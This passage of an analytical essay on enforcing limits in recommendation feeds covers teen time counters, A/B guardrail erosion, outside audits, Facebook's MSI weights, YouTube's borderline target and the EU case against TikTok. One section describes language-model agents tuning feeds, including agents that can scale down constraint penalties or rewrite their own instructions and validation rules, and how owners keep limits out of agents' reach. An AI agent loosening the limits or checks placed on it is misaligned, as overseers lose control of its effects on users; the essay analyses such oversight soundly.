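    if reply is GRANTED:
        return PLAY for up to video.minutes
    return BREAK_SCREEN               # refusal, error or no answer

# The app calls this once, when playback ends.
function finish(reservation, minutes_watched):
    counter.give_back(reservation, reservation.minutes - minutes_watched)
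```

The counter reserves a video's full length before it plays, checking and updating the total in one indivisible step. Suppose a user has watched for 55 minutes and opens a 4-minute video on a phone and another on a tablet at the same moment. If each device read the total first and updated it later, both would read 55, both videos would play, and the user would reach 63 minutes. When the counter reserves the time instead, the first request raises the total to 59 and the counter refuses the second. The feed can then request a video of a minute or less.

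Most faults in this design reduce the user's viewing time but don't let the user exceed the limit. If the app crashes before it calls *finish*, the unwatched minutes stay on the counter. If the counter is unavailable, the user sees a break screen. A replay needs a new reservation, and a video that runs past midnight needs one for each day.

All surfaces must share one counter. If notifications had their own, a teenager could watch for an hour through the feed and another hour through notifications. The video server can also refuse to send an under-16 any recommended video that has no reservation. If a team then builds a new surface and forgets the check, recommended videos won't play there for under-16s, and the team will notice that sooner than a missing limit.

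L2 depends on the order of videos, so the check must run after every step that can change that order. On X, for example, the module that places ads may reorder ordinary posts, so a check that ran before such a module could approve an order that no user sees.

The check should also look at what the system is about to show, because the settings can be misleading. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes software that Tencent uses to help run recommenders for services such as telecom payments. The software calculated each item's effective weight by comparing final scores with the raw predictions behind them. For one item, the effective weight was 67 times lower than the value staff saw in the configuration. A limit that exists only as a setting could fail in the same way.

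### Are hard checks too brittle and too costly?

Engineers have reason to dislike checks like this one, because a counter that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and no one under 16 gets recommendations while it is down. But letting videos play during an outage would remove the limit for every user under 16 at once, perhaps in the busiest hours, when an overloaded counter is most likely to fail.

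The company can make outages less disruptive without weakening the limit. For example, the counter could allocate ten minutes at a time to a phone. The phone could use those minutes during an outage, and the total would stay within 60 because the counter had already deducted them. The user would lose a little flexibility, since another device couldn't use the minutes while they were allocated to the phone.

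A hard check also enforces a bad definition as reliably as a good one. If the label "sensitive" covers videos about recovering from an eating disorder, L2 will limit those too, however much they help a particular viewer. A penalty would sometimes let them through, but only when they had high predicted engagement, which has little to do with whether they help. It is better for the owner to change the definition.

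Checking L1 takes only one lookup and an addition, but finding the best options within a limit can take far more computing. Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested this on shopping data in *LLMs as Orchestrators*. Each list of ten products had to include at least two sellers and at least one product from the past 30 days, and could not concentrate too heavily on one category. The software keeps two groups of candidate lists and improves them over 50 rounds. One group favours lists that comply, while the other ignores the limits to find unusual combinations. Every ten rounds, a language model sets how the effort is divided between the groups, but it cannot change the limits.

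During the search, the first group also accepts lists that break the limits by a small amount. The researchers describe this allowance as shrinking until only exact compliance is acceptable, but their formula is

allowance in round t = starting allowance × 0.8^(t/50)

In round 50 the exponent is 1, so the allowance is still 80 per cent of its starting value. With a category limit of 0.60, a search that began by accepting 0.70 would end by accepting 0.68. The final list still meets the limit because the last step applies it as a hard constraint, returning the best list that complies fully. A live system would also need a fallback in case the search found no such list.

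All the final lists complied, with or without the language model, but only 72 per cent did when the researchers removed the limits. The limits lowered the combined score for relevance, diversity and novelty from 0.160 to 0.156, though diversity alone fell from 0.343 to 0.247. With a stricter set of limits, the combined score dropped to 0.086. How much a hard constraint lowers the score therefore depends mostly on how strict it is. The language model raised the score by only 0.001.

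Each run took about 35 seconds, roughly 700 times the 50 milliseconds that Tkachenko and colleagues allow for a live ranking. A feed could run a search like this in advance and do only the quick check at display time.

### What gets past a launch decision

Companies also try to enforce limits when they decide which changes to launch. An A/B test can't prove that a change does no harm, because every estimate has a margin of error. Companies therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they will accept.

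Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the theory behind Spotify's launch recommendations. In its basic form, the rule requires at least one success metric to improve and every guardrail metric to pass a test between two hypotheses:

null hypothesis: change ≤ −margin

alternative: change > −margin

A guardrail metric passes if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. In one example, a team that wants to increase music listening uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, in case people only switch from podcasts to music.

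Requiring a change to pass every guardrail blocks more harmful changes, but also more harmless ones. If each of four independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of passing a harmless change, all four will pass only 41 per cent of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues show that each test must be more sensitive to make up for this, which usually means a larger experiment. If each test has a 95 per cent chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all four pass rises to 81 per cent.

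*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) analyses 1,296 recent Spotify experiments, which had a median of four guardrail metrics. Some were rollouts, which don't have to improve anything because the team already intends to launch and only wants to check that nothing goes wrong. An experiment with no guardrail metrics automatically satisfies the guardrail half of the rule.

Suppose that the margin is 1 per cent and that a change lowers a guardrail metric by 0.25 per cent. A test that estimates the loss correctly, give or take 0.4 points, puts the change between −0.65 and +0.15 per cent, so the metric passes. If the company launches 40 such changes, the metric ends at

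0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.905

of its original level. The total loss is 9.5 per cent, although no single change came close to the margin.

Spotify also tests its metrics for significant falls. That test would detect a loss of 0.25 per cent if the margin of error were 0.1 points, but it would miss the loss in the example because the range includes zero. On a real platform, some launches would raise the metric and might offset the losses. This is less likely for a metric that conflicts with engagement, because the company keeps choosing changes that raise engagement.

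The company can prevent this erosion by comparing every version with a fixed starting point. If the metric could never be more than 1 per cent below its January level, the fifth of these launches would fail. The company could leave a small group of users on the January system to measure the total loss. ACT also avoids the problem in principle, because it holds every version to the same minimum.

A moving baseline appears in Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, which describes software that proposes, writes and tests changes to the feeds of DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. The software discards a change unless every protected metric satisfies

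value with the change − value in the current version ≥ −allowance

The formula reverses the sign for metrics that should stay low. When the software accepts a change, the result becomes the current version and the next change gets the full allowance again, so the formula doesn't limit the total change over many updates.

Zhang and colleagues are more concerned about false gains. The software accepts a change if the score improves by enough in a single offline run, which can happen by luck. The lucky result then becomes the baseline for later tests, and a series of lucky results looks like steady progress. They call this the KEEP ratchet, after the term for accepting a change. AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations and accepted about 70 changes, but the records aren't enough to tell how many of the gains were real.

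The software had an option to raise the threshold in line with measured noise, but it was off, so the software used a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software stop accepting changes when it has no noise measurement, just as the viewing counter stops videos when it gets no response. The immediate risk at NetEase is mostly wasted effort, because engineers still decide which changes go into live tests and which reach all users.

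### When AI agents tune the feed

AutoLR is one of several systems from 2026 in which language models do the work of recommender engineers. *AgenticRecTune* (2026), for example, describes agents that adjust settings at three successive stages of ranking. These systems could speed up erosion because they can run more experiments than people do. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a team at YouTube, reports that agents run on the order of a hundred experiments a week, while people run between one and ten.

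People set the limits in these systems, but the agents influence, to varying degrees, how firmly the limits apply. At YouTube, one agent rewrites parts of the ranking model, including the definition of the reward that the model learns to predict. A second agent chooses which versions to test on live users. The limits are text in the second agent's instructions, such as a line that caps the rise in one metric at 1 per cent. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results at the end, so they can reject a version that broke a limit only after some users have seen it.

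*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks products in Shopee's online shops and runs every four hours without human approval. People set the bounds, such as a maximum fall of 5 per cent in a measure related to orders. A language model can't move these bounds, but it can multiply the penalty for crossing one by anything from 0.5 to 2. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, a multiplier of 0.5 lets a given gain outweigh a violation twice as large.

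Kuaishou's system, described in *AgentX* (2026), openly allows exceptions to its guardrails, whose thresholds are "attention signals, not absolute blocks". The software blocks changes that cause severe deterioration and refers moderate cases to people, who can approve a change if its benefit is large enough. It also combines several business objectives into one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another, and the guardrails act partly as penalties. The limits on the agents are firmer, because the agents can change only settings on an approved list. Over three weeks, the system turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561 per cent.

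*AgentX* also comes closest to letting software change its own rules. It can rewrite an agent's instructions and validation rules if the new version scores better on a replay of past tasks. A safety check must confirm that the new version keeps the requirements for human review. In production, Kuaishou has used this method on the agent that generates ideas, not on the one that judges experiments.

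Other companies separate the roles more clearly. At NetEase, engineers define the protected metrics, and fixed software rejects any proposal that would alter the objectives or the evaluation code. At Tencent, an agent can propose an override, and a person decides whether to apply it. Ao and colleagues had tried this approval step only in an eight-day pilot.

The strictest enforcement is at Meta, where it protects the computing budget. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a live recommender every three days. In one test, the agent decided how many candidate videos each source could contribute. If its proposal exceeds the budget, an ordinary optimisation program replaces it with the nearest allocation within the budget. For example, with a budget of 100 units, a proposal of 70 for one source and 50 for another would become 60 and 40. The final settings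 raised video-viewing sessions by 0.16 per cent and watch time by 0.15 per cent at no extra serving cost.

Meta's program can guarantee this limit because the company sets the candidate budget directly. The company doesn't control how long a teenager watches or whether a classifier labels a video correctly. An owner could still use the same arrangement for L1 and L2 by keeping the definitions, the counter and the final check in code the agent isn't permitted to change. The agent could then tune everything else but not loosen either limit.

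### Auditing from outside

Regulators and researchers who don't want to rely on the company's own figures could create test accounts. For L1, an auditor could register accounts with an age of 14, play videos for an hour and check whether the recommendations stop. If the auditor found no violations in 300 accounts, the true rate among similar accounts could still be almost 1 per cent, because at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of finding none. On a platform with a million users under 16, that could mean nearly 10,000 violations a day.

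Test accounts also miss the teenagers who gave an adult's age, and a company might recognise the accounts and treat them differently. EU law gives regulators and approved researchers ways to request access to the platform's logs, which solves the problem of sample size. But the logs contain the company's own labels, so auditors would have to relabel a sample of videos, concentrating on those that ranked highly. A third option is to recruit real users, as Milli and colleagues did for their Twitter audit.

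In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) propose a formal test for rules that no monitor inside the feed can check, such as a ban on using a person's health to choose videos. The auditor invents two users who differ only in their health, runs the platform's algorithm on both and compares the feeds. The auditor must be able to submit inputs and see outputs, but doesn't need access to the code or to real users' data.

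The test treats each feed as a random sample from some distribution and estimates the distribution's parameters, θ and θ′. When there is only one parameter, the platform fails if

(θ − θ′)² × I(θ) ≥ (2/m) × c

where m is the number of items in each feed, I(θ) measures how much one item reveals about the parameter, and c is a statistical cutoff that depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept. Suppose the parameter is the share of videos about dieting, which is 20 per cent in one feed and 30 per cent in the other. Then I(θ) is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25, and the left side is 0.0625. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, c is 3.84. With 100 videos in each feed the right side is 0.077, so the platform passes. With 200 it is 0.038, and the platform fails for the same difference in shares.

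An auditor who tests many pairs of users must expect some false alarms. If each test had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a compliant platform tested on 100 independent pairs would fail at least one test more than 99 per cent of the time. Cen and Shah therefore let the auditor tolerate failures in a chosen share of the pairs. They also show that passing need not hurt the platform much, and that showing more varied content can make passing easier.

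In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) compare each user's ranked feed with a baseline, such as the newest posts from accounts the user follows. The ranked feed must be similar enough to the baseline that it would not lead to noticeably different decisions. They chose a separate baseline for each user partly because a single legal standard of acceptable content would probably conflict with free-speech law in the United States. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends this kind of comparison to feeds that auditors observe over time, and examines how many samples they need to reach the right verdict with a given probability.

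Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a user who follows conspiracy theorists will have conspiracy theories in the baseline, so a feed full of them could pass. Similarly, if a teenager follows mostly dieting accounts, a ranked feed could closely match the baseline and still violate L2 by showing far more than two sensitive videos in every ten.

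## Limits on what the feed shows

L2 and L3 are invented, but Facebook, YouTube and TikTok have all faced the problems those limits address. Facebook's staff found that a new ranking formula was spreading angry and false posts, and proposed changes to it. YouTube set a target for the share of views that go to borderline videos. The European Commission, which enforces EU law on large platforms, has accused TikTok of showing vulnerable people long runs of similar videos. The cases differ most in what happened when a limit would have reduced engagement.

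### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would put more weight on interaction between friends and family. He cited research that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, based on internal documents reviewed for the *Wall Street Journal*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

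The company called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and gave each kind of interaction a number of points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. According to KEYT, respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The multipliers reflected this, but a comment earned its points whether it thanked the author or insulted them.

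BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the results that autumn. A BuzzFeed list of remarks that white people supposedly make had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multiplier. BuzzFeed's animal videos and self-care articles had trouble finding an audience. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists were reaching similar conclusions. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new formula rewarded.

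Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they may prefer to blame an algorithm for their negativity. But the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the parties' behaviour fits the models in which creators produce whatever the ranking rewards.

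The change worked by the company's main measures. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Facebook valued both of these more than time spent. In surveys that summer, however, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

### The angry reaction

The emoji weights were older than MSI. Merrill and Oremus report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that from 2017 Facebook's ranking treated any emoji reaction, whether "angry" or "love", as worth five likes. The company reasoned that posts with many reactions kept users more engaged. One employee warned at the time that the weighting might open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents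 show*.

Facebook later lowered these weights. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. A personal blog post, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that the company eventually set the value of "angry" to zero and engagement did not fall.

If that is right, Facebook could have stopped rewarding the angry reaction years earlier without any loss, though other fixes might not have been so easy. Posts that make people angry also attract comments, and a comment had been worth up to 30 points in 2018. Such a post could still rank highly even if angry reactions earned it no points. Removing the reward for arguments in the comments would have been a much bigger change, and would probably have involved a greater loss.

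### A fix that had to be free

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that raised a post in one person's feed if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on or share it.

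Counting downstream points could work against the person looking at the feed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a family photo would earn an expected 6 points from the viewer and 1 from people further down the chain, while a political rumour would earn 4 from the viewer and 8 downstream. The viewer would see the rumour first because its total is 12 points to the photo's 7, even though the photo would win by 6 to 4 if only the viewer's points counted.

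Early tests showed that weakening this part of the formula for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics and more countries. She told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

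That condition worked like a guardrail metric, except that it protected engagement. The team could reduce false and divisive posts as far as it liked, as long as MSI didn't fall materially. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how much the fix would have lowered MSI, or for how large a drop counted as material. So outsiders can't tell whether Zuckerberg turned down a large reduction in harm to avoid a small loss of engagement, or the reverse.

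Facebook disputes that its ranking caused political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone said some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said any optimisation will be exploited in some ways and that the integrity team was there to find and limit the problems. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and kept refining it with user feedback, according to a report carried by Canal Meio. Stone's point is fair, but it doesn't address the narrower question Facebook's researchers were asking, which was whether the formula rewarded anger and falsehood more than a different formula would.

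In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. Facebook had declared an aim and a formula but set no maximum for angry or false posts, so staff who wanted fewer of them had to negotiate each change.

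### YouTube's half of one per cent

YouTube went further and published a number. In 2019 the company changed its recommendations to reduce the spread of borderline content, and by March 2021 it had extended the changes to every country where it operates. Its stated goal is to keep views of "non-subscribed, recommended borderline content" below 0.5 per cent. Google's *Baseline Report* (2022), which the company wrote for a New Zealand code of practice on online safety, gives the missing denominator:

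share = borderline views that come from recommendations, on channels the viewer does not subscribe to ÷ all views on YouTube

L3 uses the same percentage but divides by recommended views only, which makes it much stricter. If people watch 1,000 videos and 400 of those views come from recommendations, YouTube's goal would allow four borderline views, or 1 per cent of the recommended ones, while L3 would allow one.

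The count also reasonably leaves out channels that a viewer subscribes to, since subscribing is a deliberate request for more. But if one recommended video leads someone to subscribe to a channel full of borderline material, the count excludes everything they later watch there.

YouTube identifies borderline videos by having outside evaluators judge the quality of a sample. According to its guide to recommendations, machine-learning systems learn from the judgements on which evaluators agree and apply them to videos across the site. The reported share therefore depends on how well these systems recognise the videos that the ranking is likely to favour.

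YouTube reports that the 2019 changes cut watch time on this kind of recommended content by 70 per cent in the United States. The company evidently gave up some viewing to do this, but the loss in total watch time may have been small or even temporary, as it was when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, because people who don't see one video usually watch another.

The 70 per cent figure does not show whether YouTube has met its goal, because the company did not publish the numbers before and after the change, as Firstpost pointed out at the time. A 70 per cent fall would have brought a starting share of 1 per cent down to 0.3, below the target, but a starting share of 3 per cent only to 0.9, above it. The 70 per cent figure also counts minutes, while the goal counts views. YouTube says that borderline content makes up "a fraction of 1%" of what people watch, which would be true at either 0.2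 or 0.8 per cent.

YouTube reports more precisely on videos that break its rules than on borderline videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* gives a quarterly estimated range for the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. From the third quarter of 2021 to the end of 2024, the estimates were between 0.08 and 0.14 per cent. These figures don't measure the borderline share, because the rules permit borderline videos. But they show that YouTube can regularly estimate a small share of views and state the uncertainty. A similar series for borderline videos would let people see how often the company meets its target.

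Without one, an outside audit can test only part of the claim. Test accounts would show whether a viewer interested in conspiracy theories gets more of them, but not how often real viewers accept those recommendations or how many other videos they watch. The target, like L3, covers all users together, so YouTube could meet it even if one account got only borderline recommendations.

YouTube also warns that consumption of borderline content "might go up and down" while changes to its algorithm take effect. A goal that allows this movement is weaker than a hard constraint on the share, which a running budget could enforce. YouTube sets no deadline for meeting the goal and names no consequence for missing it.

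### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, puts legal duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Two of its articles matter most for ranking. Article 34, which FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) quotes in part, requires these platforms to identify and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their services, including from their algorithms. They must do so at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider how severe and probable each risk is.

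Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks they find. The measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the companies must consider how these measures affect fundamental rights. The article, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Mitigation of risks*, lists examples such as changing the design of a service or testing and adapting its recommender system.

The law sets no numerical limit for either duty, so a platform that shows a teenager 20 dieting videos in a row has not crossed a legal threshold. The Commission has to show that the company failed to assess a risk properly or that its remedies were inadequate. This lets the law cover very different services and risks that nobody had thought of in 2022, but it also leaves the Commission and the company to argue afterwards about how much repetition is too much.

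### The TikTok finding

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached both duties. The case concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed, in which the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that, according to Commission officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations. This was the third set of preliminary findings against TikTok that year, after one on addictive design and another on the protection of minors.

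If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the algorithm allegedly counts this as "positive signs of interest", in the words of a Commission press release that Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes. But a person may watch such a video to the end out of worry or envy and not want another. TikTok offers a "not interested" button for users who want to see less of something, but the Commission found that pressing it may not be enough, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's choice.

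A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose that 5% of the videos in a feed are about body image, and that a user watches each of them for twice as long as other videos. Each update sets every topic's share of the feed to its share of the user's watch time.

| Updates | Share of videos about body image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 63% |

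The user never starts to like the topic more, and always watches each of these videos for twice as long as the others. Suppose the user presses "not interested" after the fourth update, and this halves the number of body-image videos relative to the others. Their share drops from 46 to 30 per cent, and the next update brings it back to 46. According to Martin, the Commission found a similar pattern on TikTok, where the button stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. TikTok's real system is far more complicated and has measures against repetition, so the numbers in the table don't describe it.

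### Harmless videos in harmful numbers

The Commission's investigators deliberately studied legal videos that complied with TikTok's own rules. Officials cited "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend as examples. A moderator might reasonably leave one of these videos up, since removing it would also take it away from many people who could watch it without harm. According to the officials, the problem is a chain of hundreds or thousands of such videos. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists possible effects the Commission described, including sadness, anxiety, lower self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders.

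The harm depends on the sequence of videos, which the ranking system creates. Content moderation can't solve this problem because it reviews videos one at a time. L2 is the right kind of limit because it permits every sensitive video but restricts how many a user sees close together.

TikTok already has something similar. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm well-being. The company uses "dispersion" models to try to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. But TikTok does not disclose how much repetition these models allow, and writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Because TikTok can change this limit at any time and outsiders cannot see it, the limit is hard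 to distinguish from a penalty.

TikTok's evidence that its measures work is also weak. The company rated the risk to users' well-being as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola notes that TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so removal figures don't measure whether users still get long runs of videos on the same theme. TikTok would need to measure how often users see such runs, and whether the runs become shorter when dispersion is on.

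TikTok could have made that comparison, because it ran the safeguard as an experiment. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10 per cent of users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can infer from one case what the safeguard would have changed. Companies ordinarily use control groups to learn whether a feature works, so a company that withholds a safeguard from a tenth of its users is treating it as a feature under test. An invariant has to cover everyone, so the company would need to test it another way, such as by comparing a strict limit with a stricter one.

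### How strong the evidence is

The Commission spent two and a half years on its methods, obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. That is sensible for enforcement, but outsiders have to take the finding partly on trust until the Commission publishes a decision.

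*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) summarises two Amnesty International studies that point to the same conclusion. In both, the For You feed drew children who engaged with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. In some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Dittmer writes as an advocate for Amnesty, which has campaigned for changes to TikTok's design. The studies are good evidence that the feed can behave this way, but they can't establish how many teenagers have the same experience.

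TikTok rejected the findings, calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying that they distort how its platform works. It also said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, which should be the easier claim to test. If the control works, a user who presses "not interested" on several dieting videos should see clearly fewer of them a week later.

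The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. As of 16 November, TikTok had not yet formally responded. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters story, says any fine is expected in 2027. The Commission is separately investigating similar effects on Facebook and Instagram.

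### What the Commission wants TikTok to change

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they prefer, stop using viewing time to make recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

Dropping viewing time would break the loop in the invented model, because long views would no longer count as requests for more. It would also remove a video feed's most plentiful signal. Most viewers neither like nor comment on most of what they watch, so the predictions would be based on less data and would depend more on people who like or comment often. The remaining signals could still produce a rabbit hole. Someone with an eating disorder may like and save videos about extreme diets, and may ask for them if TikTok invites requests. The Commission describes both likes and viewing as part of the problem.

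Unlike L2, none of these changes limits repetition directly. A rule such as "at most 2 in 10" would work whatever signals the ranking used, and regulators could check it by watching what the feed shows. The officials said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm for their tests. One drawback of a fixed limit is that it would apply equally to a teenager at risk and to a nurse who wants videos about treating anorexia. A regulator that chose which videos count as sensitive would also influence how far lawful speech spreads. Article 35 refers to fundamental rights, so this is a legal question as well as a practical one.

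Dittmer argues that European regulators should nevertheless set binding standards and make companies prove that they comply. Under current law, platforms write their own risk assessments and the Commission has to show what is wrong with them, which is slow. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would forbid platforms from recommending content to children "solely" on the basis of engagement. Because of that word, a platform might comply by adding one survey answer to an otherwise unchanged formula, unless the final law says how much the other signals must count.

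### How firmly each limit binds

| | Facebook's weights | YouTube's share | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Facebook | YouTube | EU lawmakers |
| What counts as a breach | Nothing | A share of 0.5 per cent or more | Poor assessment or ineffective remedies |
| Who can establish a breach | Nobody | YouTube | The Commission, subject to challenge |
| Consequence | None | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out | A fine of up to 6 per cent of turnover |

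The legal duty carries by far the strongest penalty but is the least exact. YouTube's share is the most exact, but the company holds the data needed to check it. Only Facebook's weights directly determined the order of posts, and Zuckerberg could decide how much any change to them was allowed to reduce engagement.

Even the fine works more like a penalty term than a hard constraint. A design that raised a company's worldwide revenue by 2 per cent would bring in enough extra revenue in three years to cover the largest single fine, and the Commission had already been investigating TikTok for more than two years when it announced these findings. The calculation changes if the Commission can force a redesign or fine the company again.

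Suppose a 15-year-old has just watched four dieting videos in a row and the ranking model predicts a long view for a fifth. Under a formula like Facebook's, the fifth video appears if its score is high enough. Under YouTube's target, the view counts only if the video is borderline, and then as one view among billions. Under the Digital Services Act, the video might one day be used as evidence in a case against the platform. Of these rules, only L2 would keep it off the screen that evening.

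## Limits on how long people use the feed

Several governments and companies have tried some version of L1, the invented rule that ends recommendations to a user under 16 after 60 minutes. TikTok puts a 60-minute limit on teenagers' accounts by default. Virginia passed a law with a one-hour limit for under-16s, and China restricts when and how long minors can play online games. These rules limit time spent, the measure of engagement that many companies try to increase, and a per-user counter can enforce them without anyone labeling videos.

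### What theory predicts

In the two-selves model, a company can lengthen sessions either by making the feed more moreish or by keeping people interested for longer. Without either change, sessions average 10 items and utility is 5. Suppose a regulator limits the average session to 11 items and leaves the choice of content to the company.

| How the company lengthens sessions | No cap | Average capped at 11 items |
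|---|---|---|
| More moreish content | 15 items, utility 0 | 11 items, utility 4 |
| More lasting interest | 12.5 items, utility 6.25 | 11 items, utility 5.5 |

The cap raises the user's utility by 4 in the first case and lowers it by 0.75 in the second. A regulator who couldn't tell the cases apart should still impose the cap if the chance of the first case is above about 16 per cent (0.75 ÷ 4.75). That threshold depends on how good the feed could have become. If the company could have kept users interested for 20 items, at a utility of 10, the cap would lower utility by 4.5 in the second case, and the chance of the first would have to be above 53 per cent.

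In practice, time limits usually cut off each person instead of limiting average use, and in the model this helps much less. On the feed with a moreishness of 0.8, where sessions average 14 items and utility is 1, stopping every session at the eleventh item raises utility only to about 1.6. The gain is small because session lengths vary a lot and the cut-off also ends long sessions that the user was still enjoying. On a feed with no moreish content, the same cut-off lowers utility from 5 to 3.4.

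The cut-off also gives the company little reason to change what it shows. To keep the average session at 11 items, the company has to lower moreishness to 0.5. With a cut-off at 11, it can raise moreishness to about 0.95 before the user stops opening the app, and at that level sessions average just over 10 items and utility is close to zero. But a limit on the average can't replace L1, because a few people can still watch a lot if many others watch little. An owner who wanted to protect each teenager and also discourage compulsive content would need both limits.

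How strict a limit is in practice depends on who can lift it. A user can dismiss a prompt. A default applies until the user or a parent changes it, but neither can change a fixed cap.

### Prompts that the user can dismiss

TikTok announced its 60-minute limit for users under 18 in March 2023. After an hour, the app asks for a passcode to continue. Most teenagers can enter one themselves, so the limit works as a reminder they can dismiss. More than a dozen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024, and Kentucky's complaint quoted internal documents in passages the state had not redacted properly. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege*, reported that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 with the limit.

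That is a fall of 1.4 per cent. A cap that nobody could lift would have brought the average down to 60 minutes or less, a fall of at least 45 per cent. According to the documents, one of TikTok's measures of success for the tool was better public trust through media coverage, and a project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". TikTok replied that the complaint took misleading quotes and outdated documents out of context. The plaintiffs did choose what to quote, and the manager's remark might read differently in a longer exchange, but more context is less likely to change what the two averages show.

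The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) similarly describes TikTok's time-management tools as "easy to dismiss" and says they add little friction. It also says the parental controls may not be effective because they take time and skill to set up. A draft report for the European Parliament, summarised by European Business Review, argues more broadly that time limits shift the burden to the individual and leave the design unchanged, and that they had not reduced use.

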